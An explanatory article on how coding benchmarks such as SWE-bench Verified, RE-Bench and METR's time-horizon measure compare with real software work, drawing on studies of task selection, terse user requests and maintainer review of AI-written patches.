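# How benchmarks such as SWE-bench and RE-Bench differ from real-world usefulness in forecasting AI capabilities

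## What are SWE-bench, RE-Bench and time horizons, and why do forecasters use them?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The benchmark SWE-bench consists of bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, and an AI system has to write the code change that resolves each one. RE-Bench, another benchmark, consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, each a day long. An AI system's time horizon, which researchers calculate from benchmark results, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

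People who forecast when AI will take over software work, or the research that produces new AI, often start from these measures. The tasks are self-contained and a program grades them. Much real work depends on months of context and has no score, so forecasters also have to judge how far benchmark results carry over to it.

### SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from the history of software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. These projects keep public lists of issues, in which users report bugs or ask for features. To fix an issue, someone writes a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or send back. Careful pull requests also include tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. A busy project's history therefore contains many problems that each have a solution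 the maintainers accepted and an automated check for it.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in twelve popular Python projects, which went through two filters. The first kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. The second ran the tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. It also removed any whose code would not install or crashed when run. This left 2,294 tasks, roughly one in forty of the original pull requests.

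For each task, the AI system gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, but does not see the tests. It submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. An automated grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the issue is fixed. Tests that passed both before and after check whether the patch breaks something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The average issue is 195 words long, the average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix touches 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit.

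OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the announcement of a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, includes one task whose hidden test matches the user's report and another whose test does not. In the first, from the algebra library sympy, a user reports that a function called kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test runs kernS on that expression and checks the answer. In the second, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user complains that an option has no effect, but the hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning in particular words. The maintainers had settled on those words in a discussion that the AI system never sees.

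SWE-bench Verified is the version forecasters usually mean when they cite a SWE-bench score. To make it, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each task, and dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious fault. The developers flagged 38% of the sample for vague descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI dropped 68% of the sample in all, which it concedes was probably overzealous. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the long ones as it could. Even so, by the developers' estimates, only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

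Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, checked by hand the tasks that all five leading systems had failed, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was still invalid. Their publisher, the research group Epoch AI, now runs 484 of the 500 tasks, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* carries the label "Flawed". Invalid tasks matter most when scores are high. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the highest reachable score that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones, and the highest reachable score may be well below 100%. David Rein, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, speaks of a "noise ceiling" in AXRP's *47*, a podcast episode on AI risk. If Brand and Denain are right, the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified is around 90% to 95%, and a system that scores two points above its rival near that ceiling may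 simply have had better luck with the invalid tasks.

A score also depends on the software around the model. The model usually takes the test as an agent, working in steps with tools such as a command line, inside software called a scaffold. The scaffold runs the model's commands, returns the output and keeps the growing record within the length the model can read. One well-known scaffold, SWE-agent, gives the model a file viewer that displays a hundred lines at a time and an editor that checks for syntax errors. OpenAI noted that on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 had scored 2.7% with an early scaffold built around document retrieval and 28.3% with a later one, CodeR. A forecaster who extrapolates from SWE-bench scores is therefore tracking models and scaffolds together, which is reasonable if both will keep improving.

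### RE-Bench

A SWE-bench task is finished when the tests pass. In the seven tasks of RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, the aim is instead to get the best result possible in the time available. The tasks imitate the engineering side of AI research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh, mentions fine-tuning language models and speeding up the small programs that run on graphics chips. In a task that Rein described on AXRP, the solver has to repair a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it, are in scrambled order. The solver can either work out how they were scrambled or train the network further.

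Each RE-Bench task comes with instructions, a scoring script and a working but poor starting solution. The solver can generally run the script while working to see immediately whether a change helped. The designers also prepare a strong reference solution, which the solver does not get. Human experts attempt the same task in the same environment, with the same limit of about eight hours, which gives some basis for comparing people with agents.

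The raw results come in different units, seconds for one task and prediction error for another, so METR converts them to a common scale. The starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task is to make a program run faster. The starting solution takes 200 seconds and the reference solution takes 50. A solver who gets the program down to 80 seconds has removed 120 of the 150 seconds between the two, and scores 0.8. A solver who reaches 35 seconds scores 1.1. Scores can exceed 1 because the reference solution is only what one capable designer managed. The same score can reflect different amounts of skill on different tasks, since the last stretch towards the reference may be easy on one and very hard on another. Still, with a common scale, researchers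 can average scores across all seven tasks and give credit for partial progress.

That credit disappears when RE-Bench results go into a time horizon, because the calculation needs a pass or fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours. An agent that gets most of the way to that mark still fails. So "the RE-Bench score" can mean either the score with partial credit or the pass rate, which can be quite different, and a jump in the pass rate may reflect a modest improvement that crossed the mark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a tabulation of METR's run logs, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a pass rate of 97%.

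### The time horizon

Most benchmarks cover a narrow band of difficulty. Models fail nearly every task at first and pass nearly every task a few years later, so researchers move on to a harder set. Comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 model then means judging subjectively how much harder the newer benchmark is. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, wanted one scale for the whole period, so they measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

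The researchers assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files most likely contains a password. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, security and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to around thirty hours. The other seven are the RE-Bench tasks. Professionals, who averaged about five years' experience, attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers estimated the time instead. Each agent then tried each task about eight times.

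Agents nearly always succeed on tasks that are short for people and mostly fail on long ones, with a gradual slope in between. To describe the slope, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The other two numbers, h and β, are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

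Take an invented agent with h at 4 hours and β at 0.6, and use logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of the task's length lowers the number inside σ by 0.6. The curve then runs like this:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 48 minutes. This fivefold ratio is about what Kwa and colleagues found for real models. The 4-hour figure may be a fair guide if answers are easy to check and the agent can easily try again. The 48-minute figure is a better guide for someone who plans to leave the agent unsupervised, though the agent still fails one time in five on tasks of that length.

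A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a new hire or freelance contractor, who has never seen the project before. Someone who knows the code would often need far less time.

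The curve also rests on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. This broadly holds in the original data, where the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without this assumption and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but extending the trend treats these two tenfold gains as equally difficult.

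### What forecasters get from them

Forecasters use these benchmarks partly because they are practical. The tasks and graders stay the same, so a lab or an outside group can test a new model within days or weeks of its release and compare the result with older ones, without convening a panel of judges. Rein acknowledges that METR focused on software partly because it is easy to measure. A program can check code, but nobody has a good program for judging the quality of a short story. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it means that the results forecasters can extrapolate come disproportionately from tasks that a program can check.

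Time horizons also give forecasters a trend to extrapolate. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, the points from 2019 to early 2025 lay close to a straight line, which means exponential growth. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, about 170 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. At 212 days each, those doublings would take a little over four years, so models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2029 if the trend continued. Kwa and colleagues give a range of late 2028 to early 2031 for a naive extrapolation.

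Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reasoned in much the same way in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Growth at the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median guess to 24 because recent progress looked faster. By early March, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned that the confidence interval for this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, but she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

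Forecasters usually defend using horizons despite such wide error bars by arguing that the trend's slope is more reliable than any single point on it. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the usual error on one model's horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, but much of that error comes from the choice of tasks and shifts every model the same way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the short account of the original study, points out that on an exponential trend even a large error in level shifts the dates by little. If every horizon is ten times too long, the true line lies 3.3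 doublings behind, or about two years at the old rate. The argument is sound as long as the error is the same for old and new models. If newer models are gaining faster on the benchmark than in real work, the slope is wrong too.

Forecasters also use these measures because they cover software engineering and machine-learning research, the work by which people make AI systems. An AI that does this work well could speed up the development of its successors. Rein says METR concentrates on these fields largely for that reason, because several of the dangers it worries about involve them. AI companies concentrate on them too, and he accepts the objection that horizons in software will therefore overstate what AI can do elsewhere. METR's own follow-up found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. But software is much more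 relevant to a forecast of AI research than most things one could measure. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this assessment, then disputes how realistic the tasks are.

Even the best available benchmarks differ from real work. Kwa and colleagues make their extrapolation conditional on the results carrying over to real software tasks. Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects unaided, which is much less than doing a programmer's job. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do the 8 hours of work in a professional's ordinary day. For a forecast about jobs or research, the central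 question is what we can infer from an AI system's benchmark score about the work it could do outside the benchmark.

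## What parts of a programmer's job does a SWE-bench task leave out?

One of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When programmers change how a Django site stores its data, they run a command called makemigrations, which writes the files that will update the database to match. A script can run the command with the option --check to find out whether any of these files are missing. A user noticed that the command still wrote the missing files in this mode, and wanted it to exit without writing anything. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) reprints a shortened version of the request. To complete the task, an agent only has to edit Django's code so that the hidden tests pass.

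People had already done much of the work before this became a benchmark task. The user had noticed the behaviour while reading a proposed documentation change, searched an old ticket and a mailing-list thread for a reason, found none, and saw that the documentation did not mention the behaviour. SWE-bench uses only merged pull requests, so the maintainers had also accepted a fix. The agent can therefore assume that the change is worth making and that a solution exists.

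A programmer who works on Django starts without either assurance. Some sites may have scripts that rely on --check to write the files, and the change would break them. The programmer might ask colleagues whether that is acceptable, or whether to warn users for a release or two first. Someone also has to decide whether this ticket deserves an afternoon when others are waiting. After the edit, the programmer writes new tests and documentation, responds to a reviewer's comments, and may get complaints after the release from people whose scripts have stopped working.

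SWE-bench keeps the editing part of the job, but the edits are usually small. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and the human patches for those tasks changed about 17 lines on average. The average was over 500 in an earlier METR study of harder pull requests. A programmer making a 17-line change rarely has to decide how to divide a system into parts or which parts should depend on which.

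The benchmark is harder than the job in one respect because, as METR points out, the agents get one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Review slows a pull request down, but the developer learns from it what is wrong. A SWE-bench score may therefore understate what an agent could do with a reviewer's help, even if it overstates how much of the job the agent can do alone.

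### What kind of work the 500 tasks contain

OpenAI's screeners estimated how long each task would take an engineer who knew the project, and Brand and Denain break down those estimates. About 39% of the tasks are trivial changes that would take under 15 minutes, and another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. Tasks with longer estimates also tend to have larger fixes. The human fix averages 5 changed lines in the shortest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the group of one to four hours.

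These estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix six of the tasks, including four estimated at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 494, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code. But even if every estimate is five times too short, most of the benchmark's tasks would take an afternoon or less.

Most of the tasks are also bug fixes. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that put 87% in that category, 9% in feature requests and 4% in refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Kim and colleagues had a language model sort the same tasks, and it classed 86% as bug fixes. They count the Django task as a feature request. In a bug fix, the program's design is already settled, and the engineer has to make the code do what its authors intended. Amazon found that the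 average fix changes fewer than two functions.

The 500 tasks are spread very unevenly across the twelve projects. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, counted 231 from Django, 75 from SymPy and one from Flask. The five largest projects account for 83%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some are as much as twelve years old. All of this code is public and well known, so models have probably seen it in training, sometimes along with the fixes. Most engineers work on private code, whose conventions a model has to learn during the task. A model that knows Django well has an advantage on nearly half of the benchmark that it wouldn't have at an ordinary company.

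Much of what SWE-bench leaves out is due to how its tasks were selected. It includes only merged pull requests with new tests, which favours small, isolated bugs because those are easy to test. The screening for SWE-bench Verified then removed tasks with vague descriptions. Brand and Denain note that some of these might have been solvable with more context, which an engineer could have got by asking around. Removing them made the scores more trustworthy, but it also excluded some of the situations that companies pay experienced programmers to handle.

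### How the wording of a request matters

The issues that survived the screening also contain much more information than what people type to a coding assistant. Kim and colleagues compared tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor drawn from larger projects, with 718 requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to label the kinds of information in each text, and checked samples of its labels for the benchmark tasks against human judgements.

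| Information in the text | Benchmark tasks | Real requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 73.5% | 5.4% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the fault | 66.9% | 8.9% |
| Bug fixes: software versions and environment | 25.9% | 3.3% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 96.1% | 8.9% |

Almost two thirds of the real requests state the problem and nothing else. Among the benchmark tasks, the figure is 2.5%.

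Kim and colleagues report that Garg, Steenhoek and Huang's *Saving SWE-Bench* had already tried to correct for this by using patterns from real developer interactions to turn existing tasks into user-style requests. They object that this rewriting changes several properties of an issue at once, so nobody can tell which change caused a drop in scores.

RealSWE handles the properties separately. Kim and colleagues sorted the sentences of each issue by the kind of information they carry and rewrote them in the casual, imperative style of real requests, so that they could leave out one kind at a time. They didn't change the code or the hidden tests. The method only worked on issues that contained every kind of information, which left 381 tasks. In the main experiment, seven models attempted each task three times from the original issue and three times from a version cut down to match real requests.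 The cut-down version contained the problem statement, sometimes with incidental details such as links and dates.

All seven models did worse on the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Scores dropped by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. But those two models were within about a point of each other on both versions, so the experiment gives more reason to distrust small differences on a leaderboard than the leaderboard as a whole.

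Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models to see which omissions lowered scores. Casual wording alone had no consistent effect. On bug fixes, removing the incidental details, the environment and the steps to reproduce the fault lowered scores by only 1.8 points altogether. Removing the description of the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8. On feature requests, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one of the four models.

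One RealSWE request suggests why the desired behaviour matters so much. It asks for a fix to Sphinx, a documentation tool, which reports a duplicate when two glossary terms differ only in capitalisation. The request doesn't specify whether the two spellings should become separate entries or whether Sphinx should just stop reporting the duplicate. A colleague would ask which was wanted, but the agent in RealSWE has to guess, and the hidden tests may accept only one answer. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from agents that solved a reasonable version of the problem, which in real use the developer could correct with one more message. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a test with a single request cannot measure how much a clarifying question would help.

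Real briefs may also be fuller than the 718 requests suggest. Kim and colleagues excluded from their analysis 523 openings that were plans written by the coding assistant Claude Code in its planning mode, because they wanted to study how people write. But a developer who has an assistant draft a plan first may hand over a much more complete description than anything the developer typed. The experiment also did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might be better at inferring what the user wants.

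Perhaps the most useful result for a forecaster is that every model lost a similar share of its original score, between 10% and 16%. If stronger models lost a similar share, accounting for terse requests would lower the estimate of what AI can do today without much changing the estimated rate of improvement. But seven models from about the same period are weak evidence of a trend.

### The case for SWE-bench

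SWE-bench was still much more realistic than most earlier coding benchmarks. Many of those used puzzles like the ones on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The model had to write one function from scratch, and the question contained everything it needed to know. Brand and Denain argue that SWE-bench tests the skills that tools such as Cursor and Claude Code rely on. The model has to navigate a large codebase, find the source of a fault, and fix it without breaking something else. Programmers need these skills all the time, including on projects much larger than a 17-line fix.

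Aleithan and colleagues criticise SWE-bench because they found that some issues suggest their own solution. In one SymPy task, the user proposed a fix, and the maintainers merged a five-line change that differed from it only slightly. Brand and Denain reply that users of open-source projects often suggest fixes, and that many projects ask for them. This is a good defence of SWE-bench as a sample of open-source bug reports, but a weaker one if the score is supposed to predict how an assistant will do with a one-line request, since the RealSWE comparison shows that most developers provide little of this help.

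A model that can only fix well-described bugs is still useful, because it leaves engineers more time for system design and new features. How much time it saves depends on how much of their week they spent fixing such bugs, which the score doesn't measure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported in June that the model of that name had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Models have nearly mastered the part of the job that the benchmark covers, so interest has moved to tests of the other parts.

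### What newer benchmarks put back

The most direct remedy is to set larger tasks. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve, has 113 tasks across 91 active projects and five programming languages. Epoch AI notes that the designers wrote the tasks from scratch, so no public solution exists for a model to memorize, and that the hand-written graders check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. Datacurve reports that its reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro. DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* (2026) describes a task in which the agent has to extend a small programming language to let users take every second or third item from a list. At the time, GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%. The prompts are brief, but someone else has still decided what feature the agent should build.

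*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) leaves the design to the model. It takes 200 existing programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, and removes the source code. The model gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. It chooses the programming language, the data structures and how to divide the code into files. It has no internet access, because in a trial with access the stronger models often looked up the original code. A typical program comes with 770 hidden tests.

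In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Requiring a program to pass every test is strict, since a program can be quite useful with a few faults in rare cases. But Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is a similar benchmark with 25 programs.

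ProgramBench restores the design work missing from SWE-bench by making the goal unusually clear. Whenever the model is unsure what the program should do, it can run the original and see. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager questions, but the original program is always available and its behavior never changes. A team building something new has no finished version to check, and often learns what it wants by showing users a first attempt.

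Other benchmarks add standards that a reviewer might apply. Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel AI, reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also depends on a judge's score for taste and a list of design preferences for each task. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 has the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 drops less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, the highest tasteful rate. Later in July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that the three leading models had each produced tasteful solutions to 33 tasks, but that only 13 tasks were common to all three. These models seem to produce good designs inconsistently, which makes it harder to leave one unsupervised.

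A model can score much lower on a benchmark with stricter standards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition that applies production standards. The tasks also differ, so the 51-point gap does not measure the effect of the standards alone, but it does show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of benchmark.

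A few benchmarks deal with software that is already running. ITBench-AA, by IBM and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of 59 incidents based on real events. The agent reads the alerts, error records and system measurements, and has to name every root cause. In one incident, seven alerts about high error rates came from servers that someone had taken offline for maintenance. In mid-2026, DeepLearning.AI reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 46.7%. The task ends with the diagnosis, so the agent doesn't have to repair a live system while customers wait, or decide which colleagues to alert.

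Choosing what to work on is the hardest part of the job to add, because a benchmark has to supply the tasks. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025), built from paid freelance jobs, comes closest. In some of its tasks, the model acts as a manager and picks the best of several proposals for a job, but someone else has already decided that the job is worth paying for. Conversation is easier to imitate, and Kim and colleagues mention several benchmarks in which an agent can ask for clarification, including Dialogue SWE-Bench. These cover talking to a user about one task, but not persuading another team to change its plans.

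Longer tasks don't necessarily include maintenance either. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a set of 34 tasks with a budget of 20 hours each, including one to rewrite the version-control program git in another language. Nobody has to maintain the results afterward. In ProgramBench, even the more successful solutions had a median of 3 files, compared with 15 in the human originals, and many put most of the code in one place. Programmers usually divide code up so that they or their successors can later change one part without disturbing the others. Nobody maintains ProgramBench solutions, so a model loses no marks for code that would be hard to extend.

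## Would maintainers accept the code that passes the tests?

Open-source maintainers have to look after the code they merge, so they may reject a patch even though it works. To find out how often this happens with SWE-bench, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, for a study published in March 2026. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Even after correcting for strict reviewing, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

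### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

The AI patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project in its historical state, and a maintainer reviewed it on GitHub much as usual. The maintainer either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge. METR did not reveal who had written each patch, but the maintainers may sometimes have guessed, since AI models have recognisable habits and some of the human patches may have been familiar.

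METR made allowances for the agents because nobody had told them to clean up stray debugging files or write proper tests. The researchers deleted the files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

In the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the grader, and METR counted all the others as rejected. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had failed a valid fix. The check was small and the sample wasn't random. As OpenAI acknowledges, tests taken from pull requests can be too strict. If the grader wrongly fails more patches than METR found, the overall gap is somewhat smaller than METR reports, but the result for patches that passed the tests would stay the same.

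### The correction for strict reviewers

Maintainers can disagree about the same patch, and a project's standards may rise over the years. A raw rejection rate would include rejections caused by these factors rather than by the agents' work. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged at the time. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. They judged around 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones must have been close.

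METR uses the 68% as a baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

corrected acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If the reviewers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is 50%. The grader's scores need no correction because every human patch passes the tests. The corrected rate equals the true share of good patches if reviewers accept 68% of the good ones and none of the bad ones. If they also accept some bad patches, the true share is lower.

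On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, and the reviewers accepted their patches on about 21%, a raw gap of 35 percentage points. The correction raises the acceptance rate to about 31%, and METR puts the remaining gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 human patches. Even so, the gap would still be about 18 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 80%.

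METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models still scored only about half as high by this standard as they did with the grader. So maintainers' rejection of nearly finished patches doesn't fully explain the gap.

### Why the maintainers rejected working code

METR ranks poor code quality, such as needless length or disregard for the project's conventions, as the mildest reason for rejection. A small group of rejections without a recorded reason comes next. Breaking other code in the project was more serious, and the most serious problem was failing to fix the issue properly, even though the patch had passed the tests.

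Better tests could catch some of the serious faults. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran stronger tests on leading agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's original tests, and concluded that the original success rates were inflated. More tests would catch few problems with code quality, because a badly organised program can behave exactly like a well-organised one.

The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, it passed them with code that was merely untidy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. It passed the tests on 63 tasks, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4, so the benchmark scores don't show most of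 the improvement. GPT-5 passed on 61 but wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models.

### An earlier comparison on harder tasks

The SWE-bench fixes in this study were small. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) had already compared tests with human review on 18 larger tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and METR excluded the runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

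The agent passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks for five kinds of fault, and judged none of the attempts ready to merge.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
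| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

In one stdlib task, the agent had to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The function passed all 26 test cases, and METR considered its main code functionally identical to the human version. But the agent had written a routine for counting characters when the project already had one, and had added redundant checks. Its own tests and documentation were inadequate, and its formatting was wrong. METR estimated that a person could fix all of this in 15 minutes.

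For the four attempts that passed the tests, the estimated repair time averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time a developer had needed for the whole task. So the agent had done a lot of useful work that a count of mergeable patches leaves out. The estimates are rough because METR's staff made them, rather than the projects' developers. The tasks came from a trial described in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Repairs of this sort may be part of the reason.

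The zero is weak evidence because only four of the reviewed attempts had passed the tests. Even if half of all such patches were mergeable, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four was. Both projects are also large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules about documentation and testing. A small company might have used the emoji function as it was. The March study is much stronger evidence because it had more tasks, real maintainers and a human baseline. Its grading was also more lenient, since it did not penalize missing tests, a fault in all four of the August attempts that had passed.

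### Is the gap growing?

METR fitted a straight line through the five models' scores on each measure to see whether the gap changed as models improved. The corrected maintainer acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores. The standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 point a year faster to 20 points a year slower.

The result also depends on which data METR includes. Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model on SWE-bench when it came out, the difference in growth rate falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, too large to show whether test scores or maintainer acceptance rose faster. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores in Sphinx and pytest, but seems to have risen faster in scikit-learn. The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is much more robust. It was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx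 and 43 in pytest.

Even if the 9.6 points were exact, they would not show that the models' real-world performance was falling proportionally further behind. Suppose that, after the correction, maintainers always accept 55% of the patches that pass the tests. The test pass rate rose from about 32% for the oldest models in the study to 66% for the newest, so acceptance would have risen from 18% to 36%, and the gap from 14 points to 30. Over 15 months, the gap would have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR measured.

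METR converted the results into time horizons as well, using the difficulty estimates that come with SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Horizon by the grader | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

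For the newest model, the time horizon based on the grader is six or seven times as long as the one based on maintainers' decisions. This ratio varies too much between models to show a trend. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so several of these horizons depend on extending a curve well beyond most of the data. METR draws a firm conclusion only about the level of the horizons, not the trend.

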